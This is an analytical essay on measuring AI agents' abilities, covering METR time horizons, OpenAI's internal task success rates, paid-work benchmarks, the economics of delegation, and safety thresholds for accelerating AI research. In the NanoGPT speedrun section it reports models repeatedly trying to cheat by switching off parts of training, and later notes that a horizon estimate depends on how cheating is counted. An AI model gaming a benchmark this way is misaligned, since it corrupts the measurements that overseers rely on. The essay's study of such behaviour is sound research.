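The models improved at evaluation design. METR rated the designs of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being one its researchers would want to run.

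The result for evaluation design also needs a human baseline. If METR's researchers found only one in ten designs by qualified people useful, they would reject all 20 designs from an equally good model about 12% of the time. If they found half of the human designs useful, rejecting all 20 of the model's designs would be very strong evidence that models are worse.

Models can be expected to lag on such tasks because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, and it works best in areas like coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can check. The easiest work to measure is therefore also the easiest for models to practise, and a benchmark made of it will probably overstate how well they do on other work. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult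 to establish.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

A more direct test is to look at the work that people actually give to agents. In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks from its own research staff:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures cover tasks that agents completed without human intervention, and the time bands are based on estimates of human effort, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out. OpenAI didn't time people doing the same work.

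OpenAI's September report describes an earlier version of the method, in which an AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a human would probably take and left out those with uncertain outcomes. This could bias the results in either direction. Tasks with clear outcomes may be easier than those with uncertain ones, but the classifier may also miss successes that left no trace in the records.

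The September report counted tasks as successes even when a researcher stepped in. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one intervention. Its success rates therefore can't be compared directly with the November ones.

Success also varied by type of work. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For individual tasks, OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

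With differences this large, the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of programming tasks, and researchers give them only these two kinds. If one task in five is monitoring, the average is 36%. If three in five are, it is 58%. OpenAI warned that changes in what its researchers delegate may explain part of the increase (reported in Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026).

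The changing mix of tasks could also have hidden some improvement. According to the September report, researchers were giving agents more high-level work and longer tasks as the year went on. Sorting tasks by how long they take a human corrects for the added length, but not for tasks of the same length becoming harder in other ways. Giving each new model the same set of past requests would separate improvement in the models from changes in the tasks.

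### Naam's estimate of 9 to 16 minutes

Naam uses these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Time horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

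Naam's 16 minutes is already longer than OpenAI's unadjusted data would give, because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Such failures have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7 would normally succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour, but it reaches 94% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The impossible requests would therefore cut its apparent 80% horizon to about a quarter of its length.

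He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. The choice of 80% matters a great deal here. As a rough check, METR's formula can be fitted to OpenAI's two time bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

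The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is between METR's original seven months and the recent four. The 80% horizon hardly moves because, although agents improved a lot on long tasks, the curve also became shallower. A curve through two points is a weak basis for any of these figures, and three of the four horizons lie outside the range of two to eight hours. The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. Still, the same data can support a claim of fast progress or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate required.

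Naam's figures and METR's may also be based on people who know the code to different degrees. METR times skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the few issues where METR compared them. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take". If the estimates are for OpenAI's own researchers, who know the code, a 16-minute task might take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, which is within that range, so this difference alone could explain the gap.

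Naam acknowledges this problem, but he puts the difference at up to tenfold and notes that his gaps are far larger. His 33-fold and 41-fold gaps compare real work with horizons he extrapolated, not ones METR measured. He used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's index. Against Mythos Preview's measured horizon of four hours, the gaps are about 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google, though these are also inexact because they compare models from different companies.

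Short horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, difficulty for agents barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If real research tasks behave the same way, agents at OpenAI and Google could be almost equally capable despite horizons of 16 and 9 minutes, and a small improvement could raise either horizon to 30 minutes.

OpenAI's own success rates are enough to support Naam's claim that an agent with a long horizon on METR's suite isn't reliable on requests of that length inside an AI company. His exact multiples are much less certain, because nobody has yet had outsiders and insiders time the same sample of internal tasks.

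### Results on paid work

Two benchmarks use work that people do for money, and they have given very different results.

OpenAI released GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, in September 2025. Professionals wrote tasks such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a sales presentation, based on their own experience. Other professionals from the same field compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

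The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, appeared a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. Half of the projects took the freelancers more than 11.5 hours. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

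The scores partly measure different things. On GDPval, two equally good experts would each win 50% of the time if there were no ties, so a model near 50% is about level with the expert. On METR's suite, a 50% success rate means failing half of the tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, the human standard is close to 100% by design, because the freelancers' work had already been good enough for a client to pay for it.

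The tasks also differ. GDPval gives the model the instructions and files it needs to produce a single document or similar product. This removes much of the context that makes ordinary work hard, so GDPval probably overrates agents' ability to do an entire office job. The Remote Labor Index requires whole projects, often with images, sound or 3D models, and one faulty file can lead a client to reject everything, so it may underrate agents at office work.

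The launch results are about a year old and are weak evidence of how the newest models would perform. In May 2026, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would score below 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps below 10%. He called this a strong intuition, and it is not a test result. Even 10% would be four times the best score at launch.

### When a 50% success rate is useful

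Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable performance. But an unreliable agent can still save time if someone checks its work.

Suppose a task would take a person h hours and the agent succeeds with probability p. Writing the instructions and checking the result take the person c hours. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the task from scratch, delegating takes c + (1 − p) × h hours on average. This is less than h when

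c < p × h.

Suppose an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, and the person does the task themselves if the agent fails. Delegating saves time on average only if writing instructions and checking the result take less than four hours. If they take three hours, delegating takes seven hours on average, which saves one. If they take five, it takes nine, an hour longer than doing the task alone.

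Here are the limits for an agent with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7:

| Human time | Success rate | Limit on instructions and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 53 minutes |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4 hours |
| 16 hours | 33% | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 32 hours | 20% | 6 hours 20 minutes |

Delegating a task beyond the agent's horizon can still save time, but only if checking is quick. On the 32-hour task, the person can spend at most 12 minutes on instructions and checking for each hour of work the agent is meant to replace. On the eight-hour task, the limit is 30 minutes per hour.

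The calculation assumes the same success rate for every task, though agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others never. If someone knew in advance which eight-hour tasks the agent could do, they would delegate only those and could spend up to eight hours on each before losing time. Knowing an agent's strengths can therefore be worth as much as having a better agent. If OpenAI's rates applied to four-hour tasks, a person could spend more than three hours on a task before losing time if it was monitoring a training run, but only one hour if it was writing the code that serves models to users.

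A failed attempt may still contain something useful, such as a correct diagnosis of a bug. A person can also step in partway, as OpenAI's researchers often do, and save work that would otherwise have failed. Both make delegation more attractive than the simple sum suggests.

OpenAI's researchers find their agents useful even though the agents succeed less than half the time on the longer tasks. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents for three months. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade from employees of a company that sells agents, but they fit the arithmetic, because an unreliable assistant is most useful to experts who can quickly tell whether its work is good.

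### Errors that nobody notices

The four-hour limit holds only if the check catches every failure. TechRadar, citing OpenAI's findings, reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, so researchers often have to supervise agents closely.

Let m be the share of failures that the check misses, and L the number of hours that each missed failure eventually costs, including the repair. When a failure goes unnoticed, the person doesn't spend h hours redoing the task now but loses L hours later. Delegating then saves time if

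c < p × h − (1 − p) × m × (L − h).

For the eight-hour task with a 50% success rate, the limit on instructions and checking becomes:

| Failures missed | Each costs 16 hours | Each costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 3 hours 36 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 20% | 3 hours 12 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 25% | 3 hours | 0 |

If checking misses a quarter of the failures and each missed failure uses up a working week, delegating can't save time even when giving instructions and checking take no time. More careful checking misses fewer failures but takes longer, so some tasks may not be worth delegating with any amount of checking.

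People make unnoticed mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to include them. Suppose one time in twenty, the person's work contains an error that later adds 40 hours of work. The task then takes 10 hours on average instead of eight. If the check misses 20% of the agent's failures, the limit rises from 48 minutes to two hours. A company therefore needs to know how often its staff make such mistakes, but a human baseline that records only time and success on a benchmark doesn't measure this.

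How much effort the check takes depends on the work. A programmer who asks for a faster sorting function can compare its output with the old one's in minutes. Checking whether a market analysis overlooked an important competitor may require redoing much of the research. A second model could do some of the checking, but METR's result on philosophical arguments gives reason not to rely on this where models judge worse than people.

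### What the agent costs

The sum so far counts only the person's time. To include the agent's running cost, we can divide it by the person's hourly wage and add the result to c. If a run costs $100 and the person earns $100 an hour, the limit for the eight-hour task falls from four hours to three.

Agents often cost little to run on well-defined programming tasks. The most expensive runs that Ndzomga collected for SWE-bench Verified cost $32 per task, less than an hour of a skilled engineer's time. Heavy use costs much more. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day in October at the company's list prices, and researchers ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day. Dividing the spending by the workdays gives about $420 per agent workday. If the 5.7 is an average that includes the heaviest users, the true cost per workday could be much higher, because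 the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day. An hour of an agent's work also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's.

METR has proposed an *expenditure horizon* to compare costs directly. It is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the idea comes from METR's earlier tests, in which agents were often faster on cheap, simple problems but fell behind as budgets and difficulty grew. The measure counts partial progress and combines the costs of labour, computing power for experiments, and running the model in a single currency.

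METR estimated the human work behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour.

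Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At $2,500 for each 1%, people could expect to gain about 4% for $10,000. The better agents were therefore worth using for the first few thousand dollars' worth of ideas, after which spending on people would have achieved more.

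At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. This differs from a 22-hour time horizon because the budget includes computing power and the agent only has to match the value of what people would achieve, not complete a particular task.

The horizon depends on the human cost, which is very uncertain. If people needed $5,000 for each 1% gain, the same agents would stay competitive up to larger budgets. The agents also started from code that volunteers had already optimized for almost two years. If the 16-hour figure averages over the easier early gains, it underestimates the human cost at that stage. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and that time is easy to misremember.

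The contest is unusually favourable to agents in one respect, because results are checked with a stopwatch. Even so, the models repeatedly tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but described most of them as adjustments to settings.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested and may have longer expenditure horizons. METR also tested agents only on their own, while most researchers use them as tools. A person who gives an agent the cheap experiments and keeps the harder decisions might do better than either alone, though in some of METR's earlier work, people with AI did worse than people without it. METR says a controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be very informative but hard to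 organize.

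## What automating multi-hour work would mean for society

If an employer pays an engineer $80 an hour for an eight-hour task, the result is presumably worth at least $640 to the employer. Human completion time is therefore a rough guide to a task's value as well as its difficulty. On this reasoning, agents that can do longer tasks can take over more valuable work.

### When human time misleads

A museum has 6,000 photographs of its car park, and labelling them would take someone a week. An agent could do it overnight, but this wouldn't save a week's wages, because the museum would never have paid anyone to do the job.

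An engineer at a software company takes one minute to decide whether an update is safe to send to every customer. A bad update could stop hundreds of businesses from working. She can decide quickly because she has years of experience and other people have already run the tests. If tasks were ranked by time alone, this decision would be among the least important in the company.

A person might take four hours to transcribe a one-hour interview, mostly because people type more slowly than they speak. Speech-recognition software can do it in minutes, but that doesn't show it could do planning or debugging that takes a person four hours. The employer still saves four hours' wages, so human time is a reasonable measure of the saving here even though it overstates the software's ability.

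A better estimate of a task's importance also includes how often it comes up, the wage of the person doing it, the consequences of a mistake, and whether other work has to wait for it. The figures in this table are invented, and labour cost is time multiplied by frequency and wage.

| Task | Human time | Times a year | Hourly wage | Labour cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the photographs | 40 hours | 1 | $25 | $1,000 |
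| Approving updates | 1 minute | 250 | $120 | $500 |
| Typing out interviews | 4 hours | 200 | $25 | $20,000 |
| Finding out why overnight tests failed | 3 hours | 100 | $100 | $30,000 |

Approving updates has the lowest labour cost but the most expensive mistakes. If a bad update costs $200,000 and an agent lets through one more per thousand updates than the engineer, the expected extra loss is $50,000 a year, a hundred times the wages saved.

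The failed tests cost more than the labour spent on them because they also delay other people. If ten engineers each lose an hour whenever the tests fail, the delays cost another $100,000 a year. An agent that finds the cause in ten minutes could save most of this as well as the $30,000.

### Delegating minutes and delegating hours

Someone who gives an agent five-minute tasks still directs the work. Four hours of work contain 48 such tasks, and after each one she can check the result and choose the next. If she delegates the four hours as a single task, the agent makes most of those choices. It has to plan the order of the work, notice when something has gone wrong, and decide whether to repair it or start again.

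Delegating tasks that take hours frees much more of a worker's attention than delegating tasks that take minutes. If agents work at human speed and each five-minute task needs two minutes of instructions and checking, she can keep two agents busy but can't do anything else. If each four-hour task needs 20 minutes, she can keep twelve agents busy. Moving from minutes to hours can therefore change how a company organises its work, as well as how fast one person works.

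But she then has only 20 minutes to find the mistakes in four hours of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking that people still understand what automated researchers produce, gives some evidence on how often people review work with signs of AI. It examined pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, though the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor.

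The drop was larger among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Reviewers looked at under 30% of their changes, compared with about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in common use. Reviewers also wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as before. This suggests that people hand over some of the correction along with the work, but it doesn't prove that more mistakes get through, because cleaner code would also need fewer comments.

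### Jobs are bundles of linked tasks

A common objection is that jobs involve more than isolated tasks. A programmer also finds out what customers want, agrees on a design, reviews colleagues' code and decides when a product is ready. If agents do only part of the job, the parts that still need people limit how fast the whole job gets done.

If a programmer spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and agents make the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 18.4 hours, so she can do about 2.2 times as much. Even if coding took no time, the other 16 hours of work would limit her to 2.5 times as much. The gain is smaller if more code means more reviewing.

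There is good evidence of this effect in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The number of code changes developers saved rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, 140% once they also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

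Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to how poorly AI substitutes for the remaining human work. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another, and it is zero for inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes.

A standard formula shows how restrictive 0.25 is. If AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight, output is

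Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. With human effort fixed at 1, raising AI effort A from 1 to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises output by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, so the similarity to the 30% rise in releases may be partly coincidence.

Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps on four large marketplaces but no increase in total usage, so even the extra releases may not have benefited users much. However, people have limited time for apps, so total usage could stay the same while better apps replace worse ones.

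### A company that tried to double its output

People can also change the parts of a job that hold the rest back. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that the company has accepted into its shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

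The company nearly doubled the number in April 2026, the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how it changed for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. With strict controls for other changes over time, the increase was about 1.5-fold, so AI may not explain all of the growth.

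Each code reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is reassuring, though some faults may take longer to appear.

The company's experience supports the objection because faster coding put pressure on review. But replacing human review with automated review let more changes through, which shows that the slow part of a process can change. Merged changes don't show whether customers got twice as much useful software, because merging comes before release, and Demirer and colleagues counted releases.

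He and colleagues consider their result an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and didn't limit its use. The gain was also concentrated in newer code, with almost none in old code. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

### Jobs for young workers

If agents take over well-specified tasks that take a few hours, beginners may lose out first, because employers often give them such tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Wu, however, found no spike in graduate unemployment.

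Both findings can be correct. If one graduate in ten would normally work in a highly exposed occupation, and those occupations employ 19% fewer graduates, about 2% of all graduates have to find other work. If three quarters of them find it, graduate unemployment rises by only about half a percentage point. Those who find other work could still be worse off, in jobs that pay less or don't use their training.

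Remote work could also explain the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly computer jobs, which are easy to do from home, and employers may avoid hiring beginners they would have to train remotely. This would hurt the same age group in many of the same occupations. Comparing occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in their exposure to AI would help separate the two explanations.

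He and colleagues found similar gains at all levels of seniority in the company they studied, so their results don't show that AI makes junior staff less useful. But training could still suffer. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which engineers at Anthropic often took questions to Claude instead of colleagues, which left fewer chances for mentoring.

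METR's time-horizon chart doesn't measure how many jobs will disappear, as The Indian Express points out. A forecast of job losses would also need to account for which tasks make up each job, how much more work customers would buy at a lower price, and how quickly employers reorganise.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Agents that can do hours of AI research could help build better agents, which could then do more of the research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers looked for evidence that this was already speeding up progress. They spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

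METR concluded, in findings quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

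METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

80,000 Hours notes that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. That fits the idea that delegating hours of work matters more than delegating minutes. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence. Staff also told METR that AI mostly helps researchers rather than making major contributions on its own.

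### Criticisms of the estimate

Philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs often bring a one-off jump in ability. He argues that after allowing for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact.

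METR's own estimates from the index range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. When it included models from all developers, it also got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which is a common weakness. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cites METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index could also miss some progress. According to 80,000 Hours, METR notes that mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

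The redactions are harder to overcome. METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

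Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and critics question whether an organisation that depends on Anthropic for access can act as a check on the company. METR takes no money from AI companies. Mother Jones reports that one co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR has since tightened its rules on such conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's results suggest a smaller acceleration. By mid-October, more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, but heavy use of agents evidently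 doesn't guarantee that progress doubles.

I think METR's study is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but the published data alone don't establish that it has doubled. The redacted evidence may do so.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

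1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and the growth in compute stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important in a simple economic model called Cobb-Douglas, tripling the rate of discovery without more compute takes 3², or nine, times as much labour.
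3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour over time.

To allow for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra uses a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms, which gives a four- to ninefold increase in labour. After the third step, her estimate is roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

Informal polls of Anthropic staff gave a similar figure, up to 12 times, but Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Self-reports were also wrong in an earlier METR trial, where developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR later estimated that newer tools probably did make developers about 20% faster.

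The amount of code is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as useful as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

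The second step of Cotra's argument is doubtful. Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If labour and compute in AI research were as hard to substitute as AI and human effort are in Demirer and colleagues' study, the formula above would cap the gain in discoveries at 26%, however fast researchers became. These are different inputs, so the elasticity may well be higher. But if it is that low, extra labour can't explain a doubling in the pace of discoveries. Either AI helps in another way, such as by making better use of compute, or the pace hasn't doubled.

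The same question affects whether the acceleration will compound, with faster research producing better agents that speed up research again. If it does, progress could soon become very fast. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view changed several times during the study. A shortage of compute for experiments would matter much more under a low elasticity than under Cotra's model.

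### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests agents on a 32-step attack on a computer network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. At $150 an hour, that labour would cost $3,000, which wouldn't deter a well-funded criminal group. Automation would matter more to people who lack the skill to carry out the attack or find someone who can.

Because the steps depend on each other, small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect on the chance of finishing the task. The table shows an agent's chance of completing all 32 steps if each step has the same chance of success. In the last column, the agent notices any failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success.

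| Success rate per step | All 32 steps, no retries | All 32 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |

An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps would rarely complete this attack if it couldn't correct its mistakes, but it usually would if it could retry each step once. Letting the agent correct its own mistakes therefore makes a great difference here too. Retries might help less in a real attack, because a failed step could alert the defenders, and the same obstacle might stop the second attempt.

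An attacker can also tolerate much lower reliability than a business. An agent that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of breaking into at least one of 100 similar networks, if the attempts are independent. A 50% time horizon can therefore understate the danger from an agent that anyone can run many times.

Defenders can use the same agents. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across all the major operating systems and web browsers. People still have to check each repair, release it and get customers to install it. If agents speed up discovery more than repair, attackers could benefit first.

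### Safety thresholds in human hours

Since longer tasks can have larger consequences, a safety policy could require stronger safeguards once agents can do tasks of a certain length. Companies already use human time to define development goals. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, and in October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. A safety limit based only on task length would have the same gap.

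Anthropic has tested models on AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three such tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar ones runs from about 21% to 94%.

A 40-hour limit on a model's time horizon would be just as hard to apply. The same article converts Mythos Preview's benchmark scores into a horizon of 87 hours, while METR measured "at least 16 hours", which could be above or below the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either 11.3 hours, which is under the limit, or more than 270 hours, which is far above it, depending on how METR counted cheating.

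Anthropic's current policy uses the rate of progress instead. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. This measure is closer to the actual concern, which is that faster progress leaves less time to make each new model safe. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

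A threshold based on the rate of progress is also hard to measure. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than the threshold factor of two. 80,000 Hours says METR's analysis of the company's private data put the speedup at 1.97. It makes no sense for major safeguards to depend on a difference of 0.03 when the confidence interval in METR's later study runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed the threshold.

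Waiting for progress to double also risks acting too late, and waiting for full automation would be worse. METR (2026) criticised the argument in Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Time horizons could provide an earlier warning if the trigger for action is set well below the level that causes concern. Suppose a company thinks agents become dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours. Its measurements could be too low by a factor of two, and new safeguards take eight months to build. If horizons double every four months, they will grow fourfold in that time. The company should start building the safeguards when the measured horizon reaches 40/(2 × 4), or five hours.

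The policy would also have to specify the kind of task, the success rate, the harness, who provides the human times, and how to count cheating. Even then, a horizon should trigger only closer testing and preparation. A model below the limit could still be dangerous if it can do a short task with severe consequences, so the policy needs separate tests for such tasks.
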